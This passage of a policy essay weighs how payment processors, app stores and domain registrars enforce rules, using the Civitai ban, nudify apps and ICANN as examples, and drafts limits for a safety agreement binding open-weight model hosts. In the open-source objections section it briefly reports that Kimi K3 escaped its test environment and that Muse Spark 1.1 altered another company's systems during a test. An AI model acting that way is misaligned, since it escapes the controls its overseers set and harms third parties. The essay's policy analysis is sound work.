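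| What the company can know | The type of business and its disputed charges | How the app behaves, if someone tests it | The customer's contact details and any complaints |
| Where the targets went | Other hubs, archives and forums | Many apps stayed in the stores; websites do the same job | New domain names |
| What appeal they had | Almost none | An appeal to the store | Whatever the registrar offers |

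### Civitai and the card companies

A website that takes cards usually signs up with a payment processor, which must follow the card networks' rules and pass them on to the website. The rules therefore work like a flow-down clause, but the penalty is much quicker than under a model licence because the website can lose its card income overnight. Processors can't realistically inspect tens of thousands of model files, which may be why they tend to make broad demands.

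Civitai, the hub for image models, earns money by selling Buzz, a currency that users spend on generating images. In January 2025, payment processors told it to remove all sexual content or lose card payments, according to an announcement Civitai (2025) made that October. The company first tried narrower rules. It banned depictions of incest and self-harm, among other things, and stopped paying creators for content showing real people, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Its card processor left anyway, on 22 May. Civitai explained in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that it couldn't reverse the new rules because specialist processors wouldn't start talks without them.

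On the day the processor left, Civitai announced it would remove every model of a real person. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) described this as "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said the removal had to be finished that week. The company also cited the Take It Down Act, a new US law against publishing intimate images without consent. The ban covered harmless models too, including fan art of Indiana Jones, because Harrison Ford played him. 404 Media reports that researchers at the University of Zurich counted at least 50,000 deleted models.

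Pressure from payment processors led Civitai to ban models of real people, and probably few other measures have removed so many deepfake tools so quickly. Civitai had signed a child-safety pledge a year earlier, but the pledge didn't cover models of adults, and repeated press reports about those models hadn't led to a ban. The processors had asked Civitai to drop legal pornography, though, and weren't mainly trying to protect the people in the deepfakes. Civitai refused to drop the pornography and gave up models of real people instead.

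#### Where the models went

Users had started saving the models before the ban took effect. Hundreds of them organised on the chat service Discord, and some shared a program that copied models from Civitai to Hugging Face in batches. In July 2025, 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face, about a tenth of the number deleted.

The copies had names such as "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name on Hugging Face wouldn't find them. The archivists built a separate website where users could enter a model's old name, its Civitai address or its file hash and get a link to the copy. Hugging Face could have used the same hashes to find every exact copy, since the Zurich researchers had them all in a spreadsheet. A payment company that makes a hub delete dangerous files could also ask the hub to share the files' hashes with other hubs. Sharing them would take almost no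 effort and would have made this archive much harder to build.

Hugging Face had no rule against models of real people as such, and it removed only some of the copies that journalists pointed out. Payment companies had much less influence over Hugging Face, probably because it stores public models for free and sells mainly to businesses.

Many users had moved to Tensor.Art, a site like Civitai for sharing and running image models, according to 404 Media (2025). 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that by July, Tensor.Art was also restricting pornographic and celebrity models because of pressure from payment processors.

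Some of the trade went to places that don't take payments. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that mentions of models and other tools on the anonymous forum 4chan rose briefly in July and August 2025, and suggests that the Civitai ban may have caused this. One 4chan user recommended a model-maker who shared files only by torrent, which passes them directly between users' computers, "because he is American".

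Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied one 4chan board for 41 days in early 2026. They found that the sexual AI models people shared there mostly imitated female celebrities and were hard to remove permanently. The ban also couldn't help most of the people in the images, because about 56% of the fake images and videos showed people who weren't celebrities, and current tools can make such an image from one photograph without a model of that person.

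The closure of MrDeepfakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes, is a better test of displacement. It closed on 5 May 2025 after a service provider dropped it. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, followed three other sites for 48 weeks. They used posts about other kinds of pornography on each site to estimate how many deepfake posts there would have been if nothing had changed. Deepfake activity stayed at or above this estimate on all three sites, and each had a lasting increase.

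The study can't show that the closure alone caused the increase. The US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act a week earlier, activity on one of the sites began to rise before either the vote or the closure, and Civitai's ban followed in the same month. But if closing a major site had reduced deepfakes overall, it would be surprising to see no sign of a fall on any of the other sites.

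#### What happened to Civitai

The number of people buying Buzz on Civitai fell 53%, from 29,500 in April 2025 to 13,800 in September, while the site relied on gift cards and cryptocurrency for payments. These figures don't include people who still used the site for free, and Civitai doesn't seem to have published more recent ones.

In October 2025, Civitai turned Civitai Green, a version of its site without sexual content, into a separate service that took card payments through Stripe. By 2026 there were two main sites, civitai.com and civitai.red. Sogni's *Civitai alternative* (2026), a competitor's marketing page, says that mature content moved to civitai.red in April and that this site accepts only cryptocurrency.

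In November 2026, Civitai began letting creators give a model different titles, descriptions and cover images on civitai.com and civitai.red, according to Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026). Civitai checks the civitai.com listing for mature content, but both listings lead to the same files. This arrangement keeps card payments away from pornography, which seems to be what the payment companies wanted, but it has little effect on what the models can do.

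*Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), in an analysis updated in May 2026, searched several model hubs for coded terms that people often use for sexual deepfakes and child abuse material. The results suggested that the hubs, particularly Civitai, still had many models for making such material, although a suspicious word in a title doesn't prove what a model does.

Civitai couldn't appeal the processors' decision. It says it spent nine months approaching every high-risk processor that would talk to it. Its users can appeal to Civitai, which added a form for this in October 2026, but Civitai can't restore a model it removed to meet a payment company's condition.

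### Steam and itch.io

Two video game stores came under similar pressure in July 2025, after the Australian campaign group Collective Shout asked payment companies to stop serving stores that sold games about rape and incest. Valve, which runs Steam, removed many sexual games and banned content that might break the rules of its payment processors, card networks or banks. The smaller store itch.io hid all its adult games from search while it reviewed them, which affected thousands of creators, including many whose games had nothing to do with the complaint. About a week later, itch.io made the free adult games searchable again, but not the paid ones.

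It was hard to tell who had made the decision. Mastercard said it hadn't evaluated any game or required any restrictions. Valve replied that payment processors had cited Mastercard's rule against transactions that could damage its brand. Neither company accepted responsibility, so a developer had no clear place to appeal.

Both cases went further than Civitai's in one respect. Civitai removed a category it could define, even if too broadly, whereas Steam's new rule depended on what other companies might object to. An inference provider under the same pressure would have an incentive to drop every model without refusals, including those that security researchers use. If drafters want payment companies to help enforce an agreement, they should limit their role to cases where an independent body has found a specific breach and the host has had a chance to respond.

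### How app stores review and remove apps

Apple and Google require developers to accept an agreement and a set of content rules. They check apps before publishing them and can remove them later. Reviewers can install an app and try it, so an app store can learn far more about an app than a payment processor can learn about a merchant.

App stores still miss many apps that seem to break their rules. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's App Store that could easily make sexualised images of women without their consent, according to Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026). Both stores' rules appeared to ban them. Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps* (2026) reports that the apps had over 700 million downloads and $117 million in revenue between them. Many of those downloads were probably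 for other purposes, since the list included general tools such as DreamFace, which Apple had rated suitable for nine-year-olds.

Apple said it removed 28 of the apps after the researchers and CNBC contacted it, according to Apple World Today's *Apple and Google’s app stores continue to host dozens of ‘nudify’ apps* (2026). That would leave 19 of the 47. Android Authority also found that several apps were still available after the report. In April, the Tech Transparency Project looked again and found that the stores were still approving such apps. Campaign for Accountability reports that the stores' search boxes sometimes suggested other terms that led to more of these apps, and that the stores carried ads for some of them.

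The wording of the rules may be part of the problem. Google bans apps that claim to undress people, even as a joke, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. A developer can avoid that claim by calling the app a photo editor, much as uploaders rename models on Hugging Face. Reviewers could instead test what the app does, as Bouchaud and Semenzin did on Hugging Face with one six-word instruction.

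The stores' income from apps may also make them less willing to enforce their rules. They take as much as 30% of what an app earns, which would be up to $35 million of the $117 million. Payment companies also earn fees from the businesses they act against, but much smaller ones. An outside auditor could buy and test a random sample of apps each month, so that enforcement wouldn't depend on a company's willingness to give up income.

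Popular apps are harder to remove. Apple threatened to remove Grok, xAI's chatbot, from its store over sexualised deepfakes but didn't. In May 2026, a coalition of 55 civil society groups asked US state attorneys general to take legal action against both stores, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation in the coalition.

#### Which AI products a store can reach

An app store can set rules for AI products that people install on their phones, including chatbots, image editors that send photographs to a hosted model, and apps that download a small model to run on the phone. The store can't stop people from opening a website in a browser or sending requests straight to an inference provider, and most desktop software doesn't need its approval. Someone who loses a nudify app can easily find a substitute. Cui and colleagues cite an audit of 20 websites that required only a photograph and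 a click.

Apple and Google could have more influence over hosts through the apps they control. They could require each app to name the company that runs its model and to use only hosts that meet a published safety standard. A host that wanted app developers as customers would have to meet that standard, even if it had no contract with either store. The stores could check that an app had named the right company by sending test requests through the app.

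### How ICANN binds domain registrars

ICANN is the nonprofit organisation that coordinates the internet's naming system. A registrar, the company that sells a domain name to a customer, needs ICANN's accreditation to register names under generic endings such as .com or .org. To become accredited, the registrar signs a standard agreement, and it then includes some of the same duties in its customer terms. A company that loses accreditation can no longer register those names directly. These contracts don't cover country endings such as .de or .ru, which have their own rules.

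Since 5 April 2024, amendments to the agreements have required registrars, and the registries that run each ending, to act against abuse when they have good evidence of it. Registrars must also publish a way to report abuse and acknowledge each report, as webhosting.today's *ICANN Meets June 8* (2026) explains. ICANN limits "abuse" to five things:

- malware;
- botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers;
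- phishing;
- pharming, which redirects people to a fake website; and
- spam that delivers any of the other four.

A short list makes the duty easier to enforce and harder to apply too broadly, but it leaves out most of what an AI safety agreement would cover. Under these amendments, a registrar has no duty to disable a site just because it offers sexual deepfakes or models that do not refuse requests. US authorities have had to use other powers against deepfake sites, and they seized several in 2026, according to WIRED.

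#### What the amendments achieved

ICANN opened 192 investigations in the first six months of DNS abuse enforcement and nearly 530 in two years. The investigations contributed to action against more than 25,000 abusive domains, according to NiceNIC's *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement*, a registrar's summary of ICANN's figures. That is about 47 domains per investigation, so a central body can have a large effect by correcting one registrar's practices.

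It's much less clear whether the internet became safer. The figure of 25,000 doesn't show how many abusive domains there were or how many replaced them. ICANN's Board has warned that compliance figures alone can't measure the amendments' effect, because ICANN's staff see only the cases that reach them. *DNS Abuse Mitigation*, from the committee through which governments advise ICANN (the GAC), records this warning. In February 2026, ICANN closed 745 of 912 abuse complaints about registrars before sending the registrar a first inquiry, according to its monthly dashboard. Some of these complaints may have lacked evidence or fallen outside the five categories.

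ICANN can also look for problems without waiting for complaints. In July 2025, it began auditing the registrars with the highest concentration of reported abuse over 13 months (ICANN, 2026). An AI safety body could choose which hosts to audit in the same way, but it should account for each host's size and for the possibility that a good reporting system attracts more reports.

Criminals who lose a domain usually register another, and they often buy many at once, so a registrar that disables only the one in a complaint leaves the rest working. An ICANN working group is considering whether registrars should have to check the customer's other domains too, and aims to publish a first report by February 2027. ICANN also plans to work on new customers' access to automated tools that can register names in bulk. Governments want to re-examine the 15-day limit for registrars to verify a customer's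 contact details, which is long enough for a criminal to run a phishing campaign and abandon the name.

Appeals have had less attention. In 2025, the anti-abuse group NetBeacon proposed giving customers a way to challenge a registrar's mistake. ICANN's policy council has decided to take up two of the group's five proposals, but not this one.

#### Why disabling a domain is a blunt measure

A registrar controls a website's domain name but has no access to its files, so it can't remove a single page or model. If it suspends the domain, every page, download and email address that uses the name stops working, but the files stay on the server, and the owner can connect them to a new name.

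Suspending a domain makes sense when a criminal registered it only for phishing. Suspending Hugging Face's domain would be a bad way to deal with one dangerous model, because it would cut off more than 3 million others. Even for a small hub, suspension would make sense only if most of the files were illegal or the owner refused to remove any of them. A rule for AI should therefore place the duty on the company with the narrowest effective control, and on the company above it only if the first won't act.

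### Who holds similar positions in AI

Model hubs and cloud catalogues are most like app stores. They can inspect a product before listing it, they already have a contract with its supplier, and they can remove it without affecting other products. They are also likely to share app stores' main weakness, which is relying on a rule that depends on how the supplier describes the product.

The companies that rent chips to smaller inference providers resemble payment processors. They know who their customers are but normally can't see the requests, and they can shut down a customer's whole business. A large cloud company could require filtering from anyone who serves models to the public from its machines. A vague requirement would probably cause the same overreaction as at itch.io, because a small host that could lose all its chips will remove anything doubtful.

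No organisation in AI has as much control as ICANN has over domain names, but two kinds of company have some. OpenRouter, a marketplace, decides which providers receive its traffic, and Moonshot, a model developer, requires large hosts of K3 to sign an agreement. Either could accept only hosts accredited by a safety body. The table shows how parts of ICANN's system might apply to AI.

| ICANN's system | A version for hosts of open-weight models |
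|---|---|
| Only accredited registrars can register .com names | Routers list, and releasers license, only accredited hosts |
| Abuse means five defined things | Misuse means a short list, such as building weapons, attacking computer systems and making child abuse material |
| Registrars act on well-evidenced reports | Hosts investigate reports that identify an account or include a repeatable test |
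| Proposal to check a customer's other domains | Hosts check other accounts with the same owner or payment details |
| Audits of registrars with the most reported abuse | Audits of hosts with the most confirmed misuse for their traffic |
| ICANN transfers a terminated registrar's domains | The router sends customers to another host of the same model |

The last row is the most encouraging because it shows a way to remove a company without punishing its customers. CADE Project's *ICANN terminates two registrars over compliance and DNS abuse failures* explains that ICANN announced in 2026 that it was ending the accreditation of two registrars, one of which had failed to pay its fees and keep required backups. ICANN arranged to transfer their customers' domains to other registrars. Moving customers between hosts of an open-weight model could be even easier, because several companies can run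 the same weights. A safety body could therefore suspend a bad host without cutting off a hospital or a software company that relied on the model.

Accreditation would constrain hosts less than it constrains registrars. An unaccredited host could still sell directly to customers, and K3's licence applies only to K3. Many releasers use permissive licences that don't let them choose who hosts their models. The scheme would work best if several routers and releasers adopted the same standard, so that an unaccredited host lost access to many customers and models at once.

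### Copied weights need no further service

All three precedents depend on the target's continuing need for a service. A website needs its payment processor for each new payment and its domain for each visit, and an app needs the store to reach new users and deliver updates. A person who has downloaded a model needs nothing more from the hub, so withdrawing the hub's service affects only future downloads.

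This makes the comparison weakest for small models and add-on files. If the average model that Civitai deleted was 150 megabytes, a plausible size for a LoRA, all 50,000 would total 7.5 terabytes and fit on one large hard drive. One person could keep them all and share them by torrent, without a payment processor, an app store or a domain name. Pressure on a hub can still make such files harder for casual users to find, but it has to come early. Civitai announced its ban before deleting the models and gave the original uploaders a short time to retrieve them, which also let archivists copy them. A hub that has to remove a dangerous model should disable downloads before it announces or explains the removal.

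The comparison works better for a model like K3. Its weights would fit on the same hard drive, but most people can use it only through a host, which needs chips, customers and a way to collect monthly payments.

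## Answering open-source objections and limiting the powers of hosts

Many of the companies a safety agreement would need have publicly defended open weights. Twenty-five companies and organisations published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on 24 July 2026. A later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), records more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including Hugging Face, GitHub, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Baseten, Featherless, Fireworks, Together AI and the makers of Ollama and LM Studio. Drafters will have to answer these companies' objections, some of which are good, to get them to sign the agreement.

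### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

The letter asks the US government to expand access to computing for startups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. It also asks policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with theft. The signatories concede that modified models are hard to trace, but they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outsiders can find flaws in a model they can inspect. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

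The letter does not rule out duties on hosts. A provider could sign it and still agree to filter requests for weapons. But its call for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" is hard to reconcile with capability thresholds, which apply before anyone has been hurt. Requiring demonstrated harm works for sexual deepfakes, which already have many victims, but makes much less sense for a model that could help start a pandemic.

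*Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, after people had noticed their absence. Anthropic didn't sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that stopping US businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to prevent misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

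Amodei instead wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release. The post also supports limits on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation. Amodei disputes the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, arguing that a capable model might let someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence against it would take years. Amodei would settle such questions by testing and thinks China would have to take part.

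Critics see self-interest in this because Anthropic sells closed models. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition", according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Masnick writes that Anthropic "just wants to ban everything that makes them good".

How closely mandatory testing resembles a ban depends on what happens when a model fails. If testers assume that someone will strip the safeguards, perhaps no highly capable open-weight model can pass, and a rule against releasing models that fail would ban all of them. Duties on hosts allow a milder response, in which developers can release the weights but providers must filter requests and hubs must check who downloads versions without safeguards. These controls would be enough for some hacking abilities, but not for a small model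 that could guide a novice to a biological weapon, because one leaked copy would defeat them.

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) calls for stricter rules than Amodei does, including a ban on any model that fails a mandatory safety assessment. MacCarthy notes that Kimi K3 escaped its test environment, according to security researchers, but didn't break into anyone else's systems. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 did alter another company's systems during a test, and Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor. MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing the weights should exempt the successor from the same tests. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) instead proposes tiers, with wider release for models shown to be safe and restricted access where misuse is a credible threat.

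### Duties should match knowledge and control

Open-source developers often object that lawmakers assume a single company makes a product, distributes it and controls what happens next. In *Supporting Openness & Safety*, Slater (2026) argues that regulation should apply to open source, but that each party's duties should reflect what it knows and controls.

Slater's main example is a California law on children's ages, the Digital Age Assurance Act. Passed in 2025, it requires the provider of an operating system to ask for the user's age at account setup and pass an age bracket to apps. Apple and Microsoft can do this easily, but volunteers maintain many versions of Linux, a free operating system, and some versions have no central accounts. The law also seemed to make people who had only contributed code responsible for the age checks. According to the digital-rights group EFF, open-source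 developers saw the law as an existential threat.

The legislature gave way on this point. Under an amending law signed on 10 September 2026, anyone who distributes an operating system under terms that let recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify the software" is no longer a provider. The law also excludes software components that nobody offers to consumers as separate apps (GovBuddy, *AB 1856*, 2026). Colorado took a similar approach. EFF welcomed the exemption but still objects that age checks harm privacy and anonymous speech.

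This is good evidence that lawmakers will accept the argument, but it doesn't help hubs much. California kept the duty on app stores and defines them broadly enough to include almost any public website where people download other developers' apps. A model hub is much more like one of these stores than like a volunteer who maintains Linux.

The exemption's wording would also be a poor model for AI. The exemption depends on the licence, and most open-weight licences let people copy, change and share the model, so a similar clause for AI could exempt Hugging Face from duties on nearly everything it stores. The wording is loose even for operating systems, because it exempts a person who distributes "an operating system or application" on free terms. A company with a closed operating system could try to claim the exemption by releasing one app on those terms, although a court would probably reject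 this.

An AI agreement should instead exempt people by role. Someone who only publishes code or weights would have no duty to monitor strangers, while a company that stores models for the public or runs them for customers would have duties for that activity. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes a similar distinction. According to Slater, it largely excludes free software supplied outside commercial activity and sets lighter rules for certain organisations that support open-source projects. An AI agreement could similarly require a university's mirror site to act on well-evidenced notices but not to pay for tests.

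The essay on dri.es compares AI to driving, where carmakers, drivers and bars have separate duties. It would make distributors responsible for a model's provenance and the integrity of its files, which is far less than the review and gating proposed here for hubs. But the essay also says that a repository controls the access restrictions it enforces. If responsibility follows control, a hub with reliable evidence that a model is dangerous should have to restrict access to it. The hub shouldn't be at fault for dangers that nobody has tested for or reported.

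### Power over research and speech

If a few hubs must decide which models are too dangerous, they gain power over what researchers can study and what the public can use. They will make mistakes, and a company afraid of punishment tends to remove too much, as itch.io did when payment companies threatened it.

In the United States, this objection has a constitutional version. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that the First Amendment protects AI outputs because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and because companies make protected editorial choices when they select training data and design guardrails. An essay in the legal publication Lawfare goes further and treats language models themselves as "pure speech". Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, which a law survives only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose.

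Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, replies that weights are mainly instructions for machines, unlike source code, which people also use to communicate with one another. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) likewise concludes that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that some safety laws could be unconstitutional but most need not be. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that recent rulings leave the federal government only limited room to regulate open-weight AI.

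Rozenshtein's distinction seems right for a file of numbers that nobody can read, but it is less convincing when the government restricts the file because of what the model would write. No court has settled the matter, so following Vagle's advice to include speech protections anyway would add little burden and could save a law from being struck down.

The First Amendment limits governments, so a hub that removes a model under a private agreement doesn't violate it, though researchers still lose access to the model. But calling an agreement voluntary doesn't rule out a violation, because the Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials can't coerce private companies into suppressing speech for them. MacCarthy describes the White House's review of closed models as "voluntary in name only" because companies that refuse face the threat of export controls. A pledge signed under a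 similar threat could be challenged in court.

The US government's recent record shows why procedure matters. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June order that took Claude Fable 5 offline part of "an arbitrary, post-hoc system", while agreeing that governments should be able to block unsafe models. Outsiders couldn't tell whether safety or a political quarrel had motivated the order. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the government still hadn't published the framework for its model reviews in October. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, but only with mandatory disclosures and access to the courts. A hub's decisions affect fewer people than a government order, but those people need similar protection.

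### Fixed costs favour large firms

Some costs of complying with a safety rule hardly depend on a company's size. Suppose that an audit, regular testing and two specialists cost every host at least $500,000 a year (an invented figure). That minimum is 10% of revenue for a host that earns $5 million and 0.1% for one that earns $500 million. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports critics' fear that such rules will entrench the largest companies. The essay on dri.es warns that they might do so without making anyone safer. Brookings, a think tank, considers policies that hold back open-weight companies the greatest single threat to America's lead in AI.

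Exempting small hosts would send every banned customer to them, so it would be better to make the duty cheaper. A shared body could test models, maintain a free classifier and run the second check on alarms, and hosts could pay for it in proportion to their traffic. Fireworks alone processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day on customised models. If the body cost $5 million a year, a levy on just that traffic of about 0.03 cents per million tokens would cover it. Moonshot charges $3 for a million input tokens on K3.

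California's age law also offers a useful model for stopping large clouds from using the rules against competing developers. An app store must restrict its own apps at least as much as anyone else's, and it can't use data it collected while complying to compete with the developers who supplied it. If Google had to apply the same tests to Gemini as to K3, and couldn't pass Moonshot's test results to the Gemini team, Moonshot would have less reason to fear Google's decisions.

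### Monitoring and privacy

Many people choose open weights because they don't want to send their data to an AI company. A law firm can run a model on its own machines and keep its clients' files there. The US telecommunications agency NTIA lists this confidentiality among the main benefits of open weights. Some object that open models will lose this benefit if hosts have to watch their customers.

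Duties on hosts don't apply to people who run a model locally. For customers of hosted services, logs threaten privacy much more than filters that store nothing. Since most alarms are false, staff who investigate them would mostly read innocent people's requests. Gating also threatens privacy because it creates a list of everyone who asked for a dangerous model, and a leak could expose a researcher working under a hostile government.

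Drafters could borrow three more rules from California's age law, which limits companies to the minimum data they need, bars them from sharing it for other purposes, and forbids anyone to request an age signal unless the law requires it. Hosts would then keep logs only for models above a threshold and delete them after 30 days unless a person has confirmed misuse. The agreement should also say that it will never require software that reports on what people do on their own machines. Otherwise, people who now trust the exemption for local use would have good reason to worry about the next version.

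### Do the rules miss dangerous people?

The reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, raises this objection, arguing that a US ban would stop legitimate companies and researchers, while "bad actors abroad would simply download" the weights. Amodei's remark about legitimate businesses makes a similar point, but about a ban on who may use a model. A filter on a host's machines checks every customer's requests, including a criminal's, so the remark is a much stronger argument against such a ban than against duties on hosts.

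MacCarthy replies that governments outlaw guns and child abuse material even though only criminals will then have them. MacCarthy's more practical argument is that people need Hugging Face to download a large model or a cloud company to run it, and US law can reach both. That is largely true of K3, but not of a model that fits on a laptop. MacCarthy also predicts that outlawed models would become as unattractive to ordinary users as other goods on the dark web. This is probably right, but it wouldn't deter the many criminals who already buy goods there.

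The letter's signatories also argue that restrictions would leave defenders with weaker tools than attackers. thezvi replies in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that the situation is already bad when both sides have the same model, because attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish patching. The Firefox experiment described earlier supports this, since GLM-5.3 built attacks from security fixes that hadn't yet reached users. But this is a reason to give defenders better access than attackers, and a host that applies the same strict filter to everyone does the opposite. A filter for hacking should therefore come with verified access for defenders from its first day.

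The essay on dri.es proposes that before a government blocks a release, it should have clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger rather than just move users elsewhere. The essay reserves this test for blocking a release, and it would be too strict for a cheap filter, but drafters could apply the second requirement to the more burdensome duties. If traffic figures showed that a logging rule had mostly moved customers to hosts it didn't bind, the rule should end.

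### Limits an agreement could contain

The replies above are only as good as the text that carries them out. The following draft would sit alongside the duties in an agreement:

> 1. The duties concern mass-casualty weapons, attacks on computer systems, and sexual images of children or of adults who have not consented. For weapons and attacks, they apply only to models above a published capability threshold.
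> 2. A host that restricts a model or closes an account must tell the person affected within two days which rule it applied and on what evidence. It may withhold details that would identify a victim or help someone cause harm.
> 3. That person may appeal to a panel that no host controls. The host must justify its decision, and the panel must rule within 20 days.
> 4. Every six months, each host must publish the number of reports, restrictions, appeals and reversals for each type of harm.
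> 5. Researchers who show a relevant record of work can use restricted models, even if they have no employer.
> 6. A restriction ends after one year and the agreement after three, unless the panel publishes reasons for renewal.
> 7. Signatories will not sue a host for an honest mistake if it met the published standard when it made the decision.

The first clause matters most to open-source developers because it leaves nearly all of them alone. It also stops hosts from using the agreement to justify removing legal pornography or political parody. Hosts could still remove such material under their own rules, but they would have to take responsibility for the decision.

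The third clause follows a pattern from US speech law. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to bear the burden of proof and courts to decide quickly. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* recommends clear standards and similar safeguards for licensing AI models. A private panel would be enough for a pledge, but a statute would also need to let people go to court. The panel should be able to suspend a restriction while it considers a strong appeal, except where a real person appears in sexual images, because a delay would harm the victim far more than the uploader.

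Published figures can mislead if they cover only appeals. Suppose a hub restricts 1,000 models, 50 uploaders appeal and the panel reverses 20 decisions. The hub was wrong in 40% of the appealed cases, but its overall error rate could be as low as 2% or much higher, because people with good cases often don't appeal. The panel should therefore also check a random sample of the decisions that nobody appealed. If it found 5 errors in 100, the true error rate for those decisions would probably be between 2% and 11%. A law requiring hosts to publish such figures could be challenged in court. According to a June 2026 article in Lawfare, compulsory disclosures have become harder to defend since the Supreme Court struck down a California rule for pregnancy centres in 2018. A requirement to publish plain counts should be easier to defend than a requirement to describe a model as dangerous.

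The research clause is the riskiest, because a researcher who downloads a stripped model can leak it. For the most dangerous models, hosts could let researchers run experiments without the usual filter on the hosts' machines. This would be enough for many studies of a model's behaviour. Researchers who want to retrain the model or examine its internal activity would need fuller access, but they would not necessarily need to download a copy.

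Expiry dates force hosts to check whether a restriction still does any good. A hacking ability that is rare this year may be available in every small model next year, when vetting each download would only annoy people. But an understaffed panel might let useful restrictions lapse. A biological threshold shouldn't lapse because someone missed a deadline, so the agreement could extend such a restriction once, for 60 days, while the panel finishes its review.

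The seventh clause is weaker than hosts would like, because signatories can promise not to sue one another but can't give up the rights of outsiders such as a hacked hospital or a woman whose face appears in a deepfake. Only a legislature can limit those claims. California's age law is a starting point. It protects app stores from liability for wrong age signals if they made a good-faith effort to comply. For AI hosts, "good faith" would be too vague, because a host might sincerely believe in a useless filter. Hosts should be protected only if they have passed a recent outside test, and they should lose that protection if they knew about specific misuse and did nothing.

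### The Manhattan Institute's safe harbour

Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) centres on a different kind of legal protection. The leading American laboratories want Congress to exempt them from parts of competition law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. The think tank proposes that laboratories using the exemption should in return have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models have passed independent risk evaluations.

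The proposal answers the charge of regulatory capture better than mandatory testing alone, because the laboratories would have to give something to their competitors in return for cooperating. It would also make planning easier for developers, who often choose Chinese models because American releases are irregular. An independent evaluation would happen before publication, when a releaser can still reconsider.

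But it would do little about what happens after release. It would protect laboratories, but a host that filtered requests or removed a dangerous derivative would gain nothing. The trade would also put more capable models into circulation, which makes duties on hosts more important. Much would depend on the evaluations, because evaluators who tested only the model as released, with its refusals intact, would miss what a fine-tuner could do to it within hours. A fixed schedule adds pressure to pass a borderline model, so a laboratory should be able to publish a weaker one and still keep its exemption.

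Congress could offer the same trade to hosts. Those that pass an outside audit would get some protection from liability and permission to share warnings about banned accounts and dangerous files. In return, they would accept the limits on their powers described above.

### When rival hosts may refuse a model together

A host can normally decide on its own not to offer K3, but competitors that make this decision together take a legal risk. US law treats some joint refusals to deal as automatically illegal, particularly when powerful companies use them to shut out a rival, and judges others by weighing their harms to competition against their benefits. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell their own models, so if they privately agreed to drop K3, they would be taking a serious risk even if they believed K3 was dangerous.

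Good intentions are a weak defence against antitrust claims. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. *Radiant Burners* (1961) is closer to the hosts' situation. A company alleged that a trade association had used unfair tests to deny its gas burner a seal of approval, and that gas suppliers had then refused to serve customers who used it. The Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed. A group of hosts that gave K3 a failing result on a vague test and then stopped serving it would risk the same complaint from Moonshot.

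Hosts face much less antitrust risk if they agree on a test rather than a list of models. An independent body would publish the standard, apply it to every developer's models and hear Moonshot's appeal. Each host would then decide for itself whether to offer a model that failed, and could do so with effective safeguards. The hosts shouldn't discuss prices or how much of the cost of filtering to pass on to customers. EU competition guidelines are also favourable to standards that anyone can help write and nobody has to follow, so a binding duty to refuse a model would need closer legal review in the EU.

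A statute requiring hosts to refuse a specific class of models would remove most of this risk, because the companies would be obeying the law rather than an agreement among themselves. Until one exists, the hosts' lawyers could ask the US Justice Department to review the plan in advance. The department can say whether it currently intends to challenge the plan, but its answer wouldn't stop Moonshot from suing.
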